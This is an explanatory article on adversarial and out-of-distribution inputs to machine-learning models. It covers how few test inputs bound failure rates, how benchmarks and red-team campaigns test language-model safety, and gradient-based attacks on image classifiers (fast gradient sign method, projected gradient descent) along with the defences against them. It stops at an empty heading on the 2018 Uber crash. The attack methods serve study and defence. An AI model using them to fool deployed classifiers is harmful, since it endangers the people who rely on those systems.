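# Adversarial and unexpected inputs to machine-learning systems: why the number of possible inputs defeats simple fixes

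## What counts as an unexpected input, and how many inputs there are

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Programmers choose the general form of the calculation, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it until the outputs closely match the examples. Image classifiers, chatbots, Go programs and the perception software of self-driving cars are all built this way. Such models often do well on inputs that resemble their examples, but their output on other inputs can be badly wrong. Sometimes this happens because an odd input turned up by accident, and sometimes because a person searched for an input that would cause a failure.

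Engineers have tried remedies such as more testing, more training data, rules that block bad inputs, and mathematical proof. All of these run into the problem that a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can examine.

### Fitting a function to examples

In mathematical terms a model is a function. It takes an input, written as a list of numbers, and returns an output. The running example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, is a model that predicts the price of a house from its floor area and its age:

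price = w₁ × area + w₂ × age + b

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each quantity counts, and b is a constant. To find good values, a developer collects records of past sales, called the training set, and chooses a loss, which measures how far off the model is. The usual loss for a single house is the squared error, (predicted price − actual price)², often multiplied by ½ just to simplify the algebra. Averaging the loss over all the sales gives one number for the whole model, and training means searching for weights that make that number small.

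For a model this simple, a formula gives the best weights directly. Neural networks, which chain together many weighted sums with non-linear steps between them, have no such formula, so developers use gradient descent. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to some numbers changes the result fastest. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on a small random batch of examples, moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with a new batch. Anyone who has the weights can also hold them fixed and use the same calculus to find which small change to the input would change the output fastest. Attackers use this calculation, which ordinary training doesn't need.

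The sales records come from particular places and years. The training distribution consists of the kinds of input found in that source and how often each kind occurs. The textbook's stated goal is a model that predicts well, on average, for a new house from the same distribution, which leaves out houses from anywhere else. Suppose training produced weights of $150 per square foot and minus $1,000 per year of age, with b at $40,000. The model predicts a reasonable $245,000 for a 1,500-square-foot house built 20 years ago, but minus $285,000 for a 500-square-foot cottage built 400 years ago. The function has an output for every pair of numbers, and if the sales records held no old cottages, nothing in them ruled out this one.

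### Ordinary, anomalous and adversarial inputs

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives the example of a classifier that labels pictures as cats or dogs. A new photograph of a cat, similar to those in the training set, is an ordinary input. Modest differences may not cause errors either. For example, a deep neural network trained on black-and-white pictures will probably handle similar pictures in colour. A photograph of a fish, submitted without any intent to cause harm, is an anomalous input, meaning one unlike the training examples. If the classifier can only answer "cat" or "dog", its answer will be wrong. CSET adds that people cannot always guess which inputs will be meaningfully different for the model.

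An adversarial input is one that somebody constructed to make the model fail. The best-known kind is a photograph with slightly altered pixel values, which still looks like a cat to a person but which the classifier labels "dog". *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts any input as adversarial if an adversary supplied it, whatever it looks like, so the change need not be small. One of its examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match. The pirate makes changes that viewers can see but do not mind, such as cropping the picture or re-filming a television screen, until the software that compares the stream with the copyrighted broadcast no longer finds a match.

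Attackers differ in how much freedom they have, and the more they have, the more inputs a defender has to cover. In the most restricted case Gilmer and colleagues describe, the attacker starts from an ordinary input that someone else chose and may change it only in ways no human could detect. A pirate can make obvious changes, provided the content survives. Other attackers may create an input from scratch, as long as it looks unsuspicious or carries a payload such as working malware, and some may send anything at all. Research on defences had concentrated on small, restricted changes, and Gilmer and colleagues argued that this setting did not match real security problems.

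### Counting the inputs

A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. That makes 3,072 numbers, and this count is the dimension of the input. Each number can take 256 values, so there are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible images. For comparison, the observable universe holds something like 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a training set of ten million images contains at most 10⁷ of the possible images.

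Most of those images look like television static, and no camera will ever produce them. Excluding them still leaves a huge number. An attacker might shift each of the 3,072 numbers in a single photograph by at most 8 steps up or down, which is hard to see. Each number then has 17 possible values (fewer near black or white), so the photograph has roughly 17³⁰⁷², or 10³⁷⁸⁰, variants. A person would give nearly all of them the same label.

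The number of possible text prompts grows in the same way. A language model reads its prompt as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each added token multiplies the number of possible prompts by 100,000, so there are 10¹⁰ prompts of two tokens and 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of twenty, the length of a short sentence. Most of these are gibberish, but even if only ten continuations made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ twenty-token prompts. A machine that tested a million of them every second would need about three million years to test them all.

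### What a clean run of random tests proves

Nobody can test every input, so testers take a sample. If a tester runs n randomly chosen inputs and sees no failure, how high could the failure rate still be?

Let p be the true chance that a random input causes a failure. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

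(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate were higher than this, a run with no failures would have been less than 5% likely. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval and call the formula the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported series of operations with no deaths or complications, and gave it as valid for n above 30.

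So after 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, starts from the failure rate and gets about the same figure: a language model that misbehaves on 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through about 2,995 prompts without misbehaving. For a target of one failure in a billion, the rule requires three billion clean tests, which would take 95 years at one test per second.

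Aviation has faced targets of this size. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a requirement that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average time to a first failure is 10¹⁰ hours, which is about 1.14 million years of testing with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement, from a test without failures, takes about three times as long. The wait is so long because the system handles so many inputs. A flight controller that reads ten inputs a second reads 360,000 in ten hours, so the chance of failure per input has to be below about 3 in 10¹⁵. Butler and Finelli find an exception for slow systems. If inputs arrived once a day and each took a tenth of a second to test,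 the expected wait would drop to 1.32 years. A chatbot developer can run many copies in parallel far more cheaply than an aircraft maker can, but may also have far more traffic, and at a billion prompts a day, a one-in-a-billion failure happens about once a day.

Kaur applied the arithmetic to safety benchmarks for language models, which are fixed collections of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful output. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 prompts, and the largest suite in Kaur's comparison has 2,100. The table gives Kaur's calculation of the chance that a model with a given true failure rate passes every test.

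| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Benchmarks of today's size are good evidence about common failures. For example, 299 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 at the 5% standard. But these benchmarks provide almost no evidence about failures that happen once in 10,000 prompts.

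Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume independent tests. Benchmark authors tend to write prompts in families of near-copies, and a model that passes one prompt in a family will probably pass the others. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, by Kaur's formula, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that passed once may fail the next time. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three tries. Three tries are far too few for the 3/n approximation, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63% on the failure rate for any one such prompt.

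More fundamentally, the rule holds only for inputs from the distribution that the tester sampled. If all the failures lay in a region that users visit constantly but the tests almost never reach, the tests could still find none. Kaur compared the prompts of two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks. The same problem affects ordinary accuracy figures. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* warns that models can look excellent on a test set and then fail catastrophically when the data suddenly shifts.

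Some statisticians think the rule of three is too crude because it ignores what the tester already knew. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend including that knowledge as a prior probability, and they warn that a deliberately cautious upper limit can backfire when used in a later decision. For example, if every failure rate seemed equally likely before testing, the expected rate after n tests without a failure is about 1/n, so a planner who assumes 3/n overstates the expected losses threefold. The advice is sound for surgery, where a new operation resembles old ones. It helps less with a model that is about to receive new kinds of input, because there is little experience on which to base a prior, and when an attacker chooses the inputs, the frequency of failure is the wrong thing to estimate.

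### Random tests and directed search

Suppose a system accepts a string of 100 bits and fails on exactly one string. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A tester who tries a trillion of them at random will almost certainly see no failure and will put the failure rate below 3 in a trillion. That bound is correct but far too cautious, because the true rate is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Someone guessing a billion random strings a second would need tens of trillions of years on average to find the one that fails.

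Suppose instead that the output reveals how many of the bits are right. The attacker submits 100 zeros, gets a score of, say, 47, and then flips the first bit. If the score rises to 48, that bit should be a one; if it falls to 46, a zero. The attacker keeps the better value and moves on to the second bit. Each query settles one bit, so the attacker finds the string in about 100 queries. The system still fails on one input in 2¹⁰⁰, so the tester's estimate of the failure rate is as accurate as before.

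Each extra bit doubles the work when the attacker has no feedback, but adds only one query when the attacker can see the score. Trained models tend to provide a good deal of this kind of feedback. An image classifier typically computes a probability for each label, and those probabilities shift slightly whenever a pixel changes. An attacker who has the weights can also compute the gradient, which gives a promising direction for changing all 3,072 numbers at once, and attacks on image classifiers work this way. Real models are more complicated than the bit string, since the effect of one pixel depends on the others and a search can get stuck. But the attacker rarely needs one particular input, because any input that makes the model fail is enough.

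Random testing therefore measures the average case, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Gilmer and colleagues stress that it matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers had to choose a method before the defender built the model, their inputs would form a distribution that the defender could sample for testing and training. When the attacker moves second and tailors inputs to the finished model, there is no fixed distribution to sample, so a limit of 3/n from earlier tests does not apply to what the attacker will send.

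Testers can search too, through red-team campaigns in which people attack their own side's model and adapt each attempt to the result of the last. Kaur considers a campaign that has a 90% chance of drawing harmful output from an unsafe model and a 10% chance with an acceptable one. If the campaign finds no harmful output, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting that much evidence from a fixed benchmark would take roughly 4,400 prompts, all without harmful output, to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate. The percentages are illustrative, and few laboratories publish the real ones. A campaign also counts as a single trial however many prompts it contains, because the attempts depend on one another. If a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against both unsafe and acceptable models, its failure is no evidence of which kind the model is.

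### Prediction error, and why training barely touches rare inputs

Prediction error is the gap between what a system predicted and what it observed. For a quantity such as a price or a temperature, the usual measure is the squared error. If the forecast is 20 degrees, the squared error is 9 on a day that reaches 23 and 36 on a day that reaches 26, so doubling the miss quadruples the squared error.

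Many systems give probabilities instead of single values. For these, the unexpectedness of an outcome is measured by its surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the system gave it. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. An outcome with a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit of surprisal, and one with a probability of 1/1024, or 1/2¹⁰, has 10 bits. A certain outcome has zero surprisal, and an outcome given probability zero has infinite surprisal. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and its training loss is the average surprisal of the tokens that actually came next.

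The average loss is the sum, over all inputs x, of P(x) × loss(x), where P(x) is how often x occurs. Suppose one kind of input turns up once in a billion examples, and the model has a loss of 20 bits on it, meaning that it gives the right answer a probability of about one in a million. This adds 0.00000002 bits to the average. Improving by a thousandth of a bit on inputs that make up 1% of the data would lower the average by 0.00001 bits, which is 500 times more than eliminating the rare failure would. Gradient descent weights examples by their frequency in the same way, so common inputs dominate almost every step.

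The calculation also assumes that the rare input is in the training set. In a set of ten million examples, an input with a frequency of one in a billion has about a 1% chance of appearing. If it is absent, it contributes nothing to the gradient, and the model's output for it depends on weights learned from other examples.

Often that output is fine, as with the colour photographs of cats, because neural networks do generalise. But two models can have the same average loss and behave differently on inputs that neither was trained on. Held-out examples, which developers keep back from training to test the model, may not reveal the difference, since they come from the same distribution as the training data. Gilmer and colleagues make this point about the failures that attackers exploit. It also applies to the house-price model, where a developer could lower the average error on ordinary sales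 and in the process push the predicted price of the 400-year-old cottage further below zero.

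## Image classifiers: why a small change is enough to flip the answer

In 2013 two research groups, one including Christian Szegedy and the other Battista Biggio, showed that they could change a classifier's answer by altering an image so slightly that people often could not see the difference. A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation and an attack that needs only one gradient calculation. Their fast gradient sign method calculates how the loss responds to each pixel value, then moves every value by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) recount in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that researchers then proposed many defences, and new attacks quickly broke most of them.

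Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck. In the standard test, the attacker may change each of the 3,072 values in a photograph by at most 8 brightness steps out of 255. RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers under attack, includes one network with no defence for comparison. That network labels 94.78% of the unaltered test photographs correctly and 0% of the attacked ones.

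### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues traced the effect to the way networks add up their inputs. The simplest case is a linear model, which computes a score from n pixel values between 0 and 1:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. The attacker adds 8/255, or about 0.0314, to each pixel value with a positive weight and subtracts it from each one with a negative weight. Every change then adds 0.1 × 0.0314 = 0.00314 to the score. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel each other out, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of n.

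| Image | Values | Shift from aligned changes | Typical shift from random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 9.6 | 0.17 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 472 | 1.2 |

The aligned changes have √n times the effect of the random ones, which is 55 times for the small image and 388 times for the large one. A classifier can therefore handle camera noise well and still fail when an attacker makes changes of the same size.

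The jump from 9.6 to 472 depends on keeping the weights at 0.1. Developers usually start with smaller weights when a layer has more inputs, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. If the weights were exactly 1/√n, the aligned shift would be 1.7 for the small image and 12 for the large one. The random shift would be about 0.03 for both, so the aligned shift would still be √n times as large.

Over a short distance, a neural network's output changes almost linearly, with the gradient in place of a linear model's weights. If the network were exactly linear, one step along the signs of the gradient would be the best possible attack. In practice, attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time do better, which Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, count against linearity as a full explanation. The many-step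 attack is called projected gradient descent. After each step, it moves any pixel value that has changed by more than 8/255 back to that limit.

### Training on attacked images

If ordinary training leaves the network open to such changes, an obvious remedy is to put them into the training. Adversarial training attacks each training image, keeps the correct label, and adjusts the weights to get the attacked image right. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that achieve

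min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In this formula, x is an image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change, f_θ the network and L the loss. No entry of δ may exceed 8/255 in absolute value. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the most damaging change to each image. In the outer minimum, the developer tries to find weights that perform well despite these changes. Ordinary training has the same form with δ fixed at zero.

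Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it, typically with ten steps of projected gradient descent. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that this makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. Approximations that need less computation can fail badly. Early versions of adversarial training used the one-step attack, and the resulting networks soon proved vulnerable to attacks with several steps.

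The full method has held up better than its rivals, but progress has been slow. Robust accuracy is the share of test images still classified correctly after the attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was 44.04% for a well-known 2018 network by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. By late 2020 the best entry on RobustBench had reached 65.87%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best figure is now 75.28%, from a 2024 model. Even that model gets about one in four images wrong after a change that is hard to see.

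Hardening also makes a model less accurate on ordinary photographs. The most robust model gets 93.6% of them right, while the best undefended model gets 99.5%, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Some of that difference comes from the choice of network. Bunzel compared defended CIFAR-10 models with undefended ones of the same or a closely related design and found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the most robust model scores 78.8% on ordinary images and 62.12% under attack, even though the attacker there may change each value by only 4/255.

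More computing power helps, but not enough. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on between 5 and 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images and fitted a formula to the results. They used what they learned to train a larger model on 300 million images, which reached 74% robust accuracy. By their formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited, perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

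They also showed attacked images to people and estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90% too. In roughly a tenth of the images, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. One picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to the participants. The human study was small, and the 90% plateau for models is extrapolated from one family of networks. If both estimates are about right, the best model is about 15 points below the achievable accuracy, although it is 25 points below a perfect score.

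Even the 75.28% score is an upper estimate, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no damaging change exists. A guarantee for every allowed change requires a mathematical proof, which is a separate line of research. The score also doesn't cover the cropped or re-filmed images that Gilmer and colleagues considered, or an attacker who keeps searching after each round of retraining, as opponents of Go programs can.

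### Concentration of measure

The slow progress led some researchers to ask whether any classifier could resist such attacks. Their argument starts from a fact about spaces with many dimensions. On an ordinary ball, the northern half of the surface plus every point within a tenth of a radius of it covers about 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the same small step covers all but about one part in 70 million, because nearly all the surface of such a sphere lies close to its equator, wherever the equator is drawn.

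This is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that fills at least half the space, whatever the region's shape. For the sphere, an isoperimetric inequality shows that if you expand a region covering at least half the surface by some distance in every direction, it will cover at least as much of the surface as a half-sphere expanded by the same distance.

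Shafahi and colleagues applied a version of this to images. If every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, an image with n values is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and a classifier divides the cube into regions, one for each label. If one class's region takes up no more than half the cube, the other regions together fill at least half, so nearly every point in the cube is close to them. The points in that class's region that are more than a distance ε from every other region have a total volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε), where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

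The last step is to ask how many real images of the class could be in that safe volume. Let U be the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube, with U = 1 for a class spread perfectly evenly. The probability of landing in the safe volume is at most U times its size. So for a random image of the class, the chance that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that a change of length ε or less will flip the answer, is at least

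1 − U × e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

The theorem as first published has 2π in the exponent. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a typing error and that the proof gives π.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 99.3%. A change of length 1, spread evenly across the image, moves each value by 4.6 brightness steps in an image with 3,072 values, but by only 0.66 of a step in one with 150,528. The guarantee is the same for both images, but the change is far harder to see in the larger one.

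The guarantee is weak when U is large. A class with U = 1 would look like television static, since its images would fill the cube evenly. If a class used only half the range of each pixel value, it would occupy (1/2)³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U would be at least 2³⁰⁷². The formula would then give a negative number, and so no guarantee, until ε reached about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube (22.6). Real photographs are much more concentrated than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

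Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by itself. They took MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits, and enlarged the images by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the distance that the best possible classifier can withstand. Since the image then has four times as many pixels, the change per pixel stays the same. Adding pixels without adding detail therefore does not create any new unavoidable weakness.

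On the enlarged digits, classifiers with adversarial training behaved roughly as the theorem predicts, but undefended classifiers became easier to fool, which suggests a fault in ordinary training. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 have 3,136 values, about as many as the 3,072 in CIFAR-10 photographs, and both datasets have ten classes. The photographs were still far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the variety of the images matters more than the number of pixels.

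### The same pictures at four resolutions

Enlarged digits are an artificial case, since a real high-resolution photograph contains detail that a small one lacks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank large pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side. They used three datasets: photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, photographs of 30 dishes, and AI-generated pictures to be classified by which of ten image generators made them. For each dataset and resolution, they trained a separate network for every combination of four network designs and four treatments (no defence, JPEG compression, denoising and adversarial training), 192 networks in all.

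They first checked whether the classes are spread out enough for the bound to apply. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the main directions in which the images vary, and calculated λ = −ln(volume)/n. A larger λ means a smaller box. For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube, and 2.91 at 96 by 96.

With λ at 0.80, the bound gives no information until the mean squared error (the average squared change per pixel value) exceeds about 0.25, which means changing a typical value by half the full brightness range. The attacks that worked on these networks typically needed errors of 0.0001 or less. The volumes are rough, because measuring them took at least 30,000 images per class and the researchers had to produce most of these by rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. But better estimates of the volumes would not fix a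 bound that is off by a factor of thousands.

Concentrated classes are encouraging in theory, because Pal, Sulam and Vidal showed that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in this way. The classes must also lie far enough apart, and nobody knows how to check that for real photographs.

The attacks still needed smaller changes per pixel as the resolution rose. For each network, the researchers found the mean squared error at which they could fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows this error on the seed photographs for the undefended CLIP model, a network that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures, used here with a small classifier on top. The last column gives the total squared distance, which is the error multiplied by the number of values.

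| Resolution | Values | Mean squared error | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.021 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 9.02 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.044 |
| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 3.66 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.072 |
| 400 × 400 | 480,000 | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.083 |

The error per value fell tenfold, but the total squared distance rose about fourfold, so whether the attack got easier depends on the measure. If visibility matters most, error per value is the better measure, and by that measure the attack did get easier. The fourfold rise in total squared distance lies between two simpler cases. The rise would have been 39-fold, in step with the number of pixels, if the larger pictures had been enlarged copies of the small digits, and there would have been no rise if the attacker needed the same distance in any dimension, as in the linear argument with weights of 1/√n.

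CLIP resizes every picture to 224 by 224 before processing it, so the network received the same number of values in all four cases. The cases differed in how much detail the picture had and how many values the attacker could set. The typical change is about a third of one brightness step at 64 pixels and a tenth of a step at 400. An ordinary image file stores whole steps, so an attacker who had to submit such a file would probably need larger changes.

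Other networks show the same pattern as CLIP. For the most robust network at each resolution, the mean squared error needed for attacks to succeed 90% of the time fell about sixfold between 64 and 400 pixels on the food photographs and more than twentyfold on the AI-generated pictures. ResNet-50, an undefended network, got weaker by both measures on those AI-generated pictures, with the total squared distance falling from 0.085 to 0.025. Forcing a particular wrong label usually took only two to four times the mean squared error needed to force any wrong label.

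Some of the four treatments helped much more than others. These are the errors needed for 90% success on the food photographs, in millionths, so a higher number means a more robust network.

| Treatment | ResNet-50, 64 px | ResNet-50, 400 px | CLIP, 64 px | CLIP, 400 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13.5 | 1.72 | 3.99 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 18.6 | 1.21 | 2.00 | 0.41 |
| Denoising | 19.2 | 2.63 | 60.4 | 11.2 |
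| Adversarial training | 316 | 56.8 | 6.58 | 1.33 |

JPEG compression discards fine detail, which may include the attacker's changes. It made ResNet-50 slightly more robust at 64 pixels and slightly less at 400, and it made CLIP worse at both. Denoising helped CLIP a great deal and ResNet-50 only a little. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not say whether their attack took the compression or denoising into account. This matters because attackers who adapted to earlier defences of this type broke them.

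Adversarial training increased ResNet-50's robustness by a factor of 23 at 64 pixels and 33 at 400. It did little for CLIP, perhaps because the main part of the model stayed frozen and only the small classifier on top could learn. Across the three datasets and four resolutions, an adversarially trained network was the most robust in 11 of the 12 cases. But adversarially trained networks were still less robust at higher resolutions. On the food photographs, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 tolerated less than a fifth as much error per value at 400 pixels as at 64.

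### How many images a network would call a cat

In the resolution experiment, the attacks worked even though the data turned out to be concentrated, so the spread of the data cannot fully explain why they work. Salvatore and colleagues studied the network instead, asking how wide a range of images it would classify as cats. A person would call only a narrow range of images cats.

They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. To sample from it, they start with an image of random noise and compute the gradient of the class's log-probability with respect to the pixels. They take a small step in that direction, reset any pixel value that has left the range from 0 to 1, and repeat until the probability passes 90%. They do this from different noise images to collect up to a million samples for a class.

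Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are now the variances of the samples along each of their main directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This measure equals 10 when ten directions have equal variance and the others have none. Real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class scored about 10, while the images that an undefended network confidently assigned to a class scored about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 for the photographs and at least 500 for the network's images. In an ImageNet network, a class covered more than 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions. CLIP gave similar results, both for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a meaningless string of letters. Almost all of these images look like static.

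Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from undefended ones to some of the most robust available. The dimension tended to be lower for more robust networks, and a random noise image had to move further before they confidently assigned it to the class. Even for the most robust networks, the dimension was about 250, compared with 10 for photographs. In a few classes it dropped to around 100, and some of the samples from those classes did look like a horse, a dog or a deer.

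The figure of 3,060 needs careful interpretation because every sample starts as noise. If a tiny step is enough to produce a confident "cat", the sample is still almost pure noise when the search stops, and a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. So for a weak network the ratio largely reflects the starting points. It is still informative that a confident "cat" lies close to every starting point. But dimension and distance are not independent evidence, since a longer search both covers more distance and removes more of the noise. Searches that started from photographs instead of noise covered slightly shorter distances and ranked the networks in much the same way.

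To explain why dimension should matter, Salvatore and colleagues replace the manifold with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that extends in d of the D available directions. They place its centre at random in the cube and calculate the expected squared distance from a random image to it:

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of these, the squared difference between the image and the centre averages 1/6, and only moving the image can close the gap. The second term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid does extend, where the image has to move only as far as the surface. R is a kind of average radius. With D = 3,072 and d = 10, the squared distance is about 510, close to the average squared distance of 512 between two random images. As d rises, the first term shrinks steadily to zero.

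The model shows how a higher dimension can bring a class closer, but its distances are still larger than those real attacks cover. The paper gives a squared distance of about 50 for an ellipsoid that extends in all 3,072 directions, though putting the stated radii into the formula gives about 11. An attack that moves every value by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only 3. Size matters as much as dimension, since a ball with a radius of 1 that extends in all 3,072 directions would be at a squared distance of about 468, nearly as far away as the ten-dimensional ellipsoid.

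The comparison of the 18 networks is also limited because robustness and dimension changed together. Adversarial training may change both without one causing the other. A clearer test would be to reduce the dimension by another method and measure whether robustness also changed.

### Fragile but useful features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a rival explanation. It argues that photographs contain patterns that help to predict the label but that people cannot perceive. A faint texture might be slightly more common in pictures of cats. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that lowers the loss, whether or not a person could see it. Many of these patterns are fragile, so a small change to the pixels can erase them or add the pattern of another class. On this view, an attack on a dog photograph adds real evidence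 for "cat" that only the network can use, and the network makes no mistake in responding to it.

The main evidence comes from an experiment with deliberately wrong labels. The researchers altered a photograph of, say, a dog until a network answered "cat", then labelled the altered photograph "cat", although any person would still see a dog. They did this for a whole training set and trained a new network on it. The new network did well on unaltered photographs with correct labels. The only thing linking the training pictures to their labels was the small changes, so those changes must have contained something that also helps to recognise real cats. In a companion experiment, the researchers tried to remove the fragile patterns from the training images. Networks trained on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks during training, were fairly robust.

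Geometry alone doesn't predict the first result. If attacks worked only because some region labelled "cat" is always nearby, the changes would reflect only quirks of one network's boundaries, and a second network couldn't learn anything about real cats from them.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) concludes that the fragile patterns alone are less useful than ordinary features for learning general-purpose representations of images, and in that sense are not real features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit fragile features from what it calls adversarial bugs, which are blind spots in one particular set of weights. If both kinds exist, the experiment with wrong labels is evidence only about the first kind.

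The best evidence for the geometric explanation comes from untrained networks. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that networks with random weights have adversarial examples, which therefore can't result from patterns learned from photographs. With high probability, changing the input by about 1/√d of its length, up to a constant factor, is enough to flip the output. Here d is the number of values at each position of the input. For a network that takes in the whole image at once, d is the full dimension of the image, so the change is small. For a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, d is just three values per pixel, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a small change is enough. The theorem also covers only untrained networks, and training could add other weaknesses.

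Salvatore and colleagues argue against the fragile-features view by pointing out that robust networks accept a smaller set of images overall, as well as ignoring certain features. This does not separate the two explanations very well, because ignoring fragile features would also shrink the set. A network that had stopped responding to thousands of faint patterns would need larger and more coherent changes before it accepted a noise image as a cat.

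Two results fit the fragile-features explanation better. First, in the resolution experiment, robustness fell most steeply in the task of naming the image generator, where the networks had to rely on weak cues. Second, Bunzel found that defended CIFAR-10 models were 7.6 points less accurate on ordinary photographs than undefended ones. If fragile patterns help to predict the label, a network that stops using them should make more mistakes. But adversarial training is also a harder task that needs more data, which could explain part of that gap.

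Both explanations may be right. In the linear example, fragile features would explain why training gives so many pixels a small weight instead of zero, and the number of dimensions explains how changes of 0.00314 can add up to 9.6.

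## The 2018 Uber test-car crash: a street scene outside the designers' list

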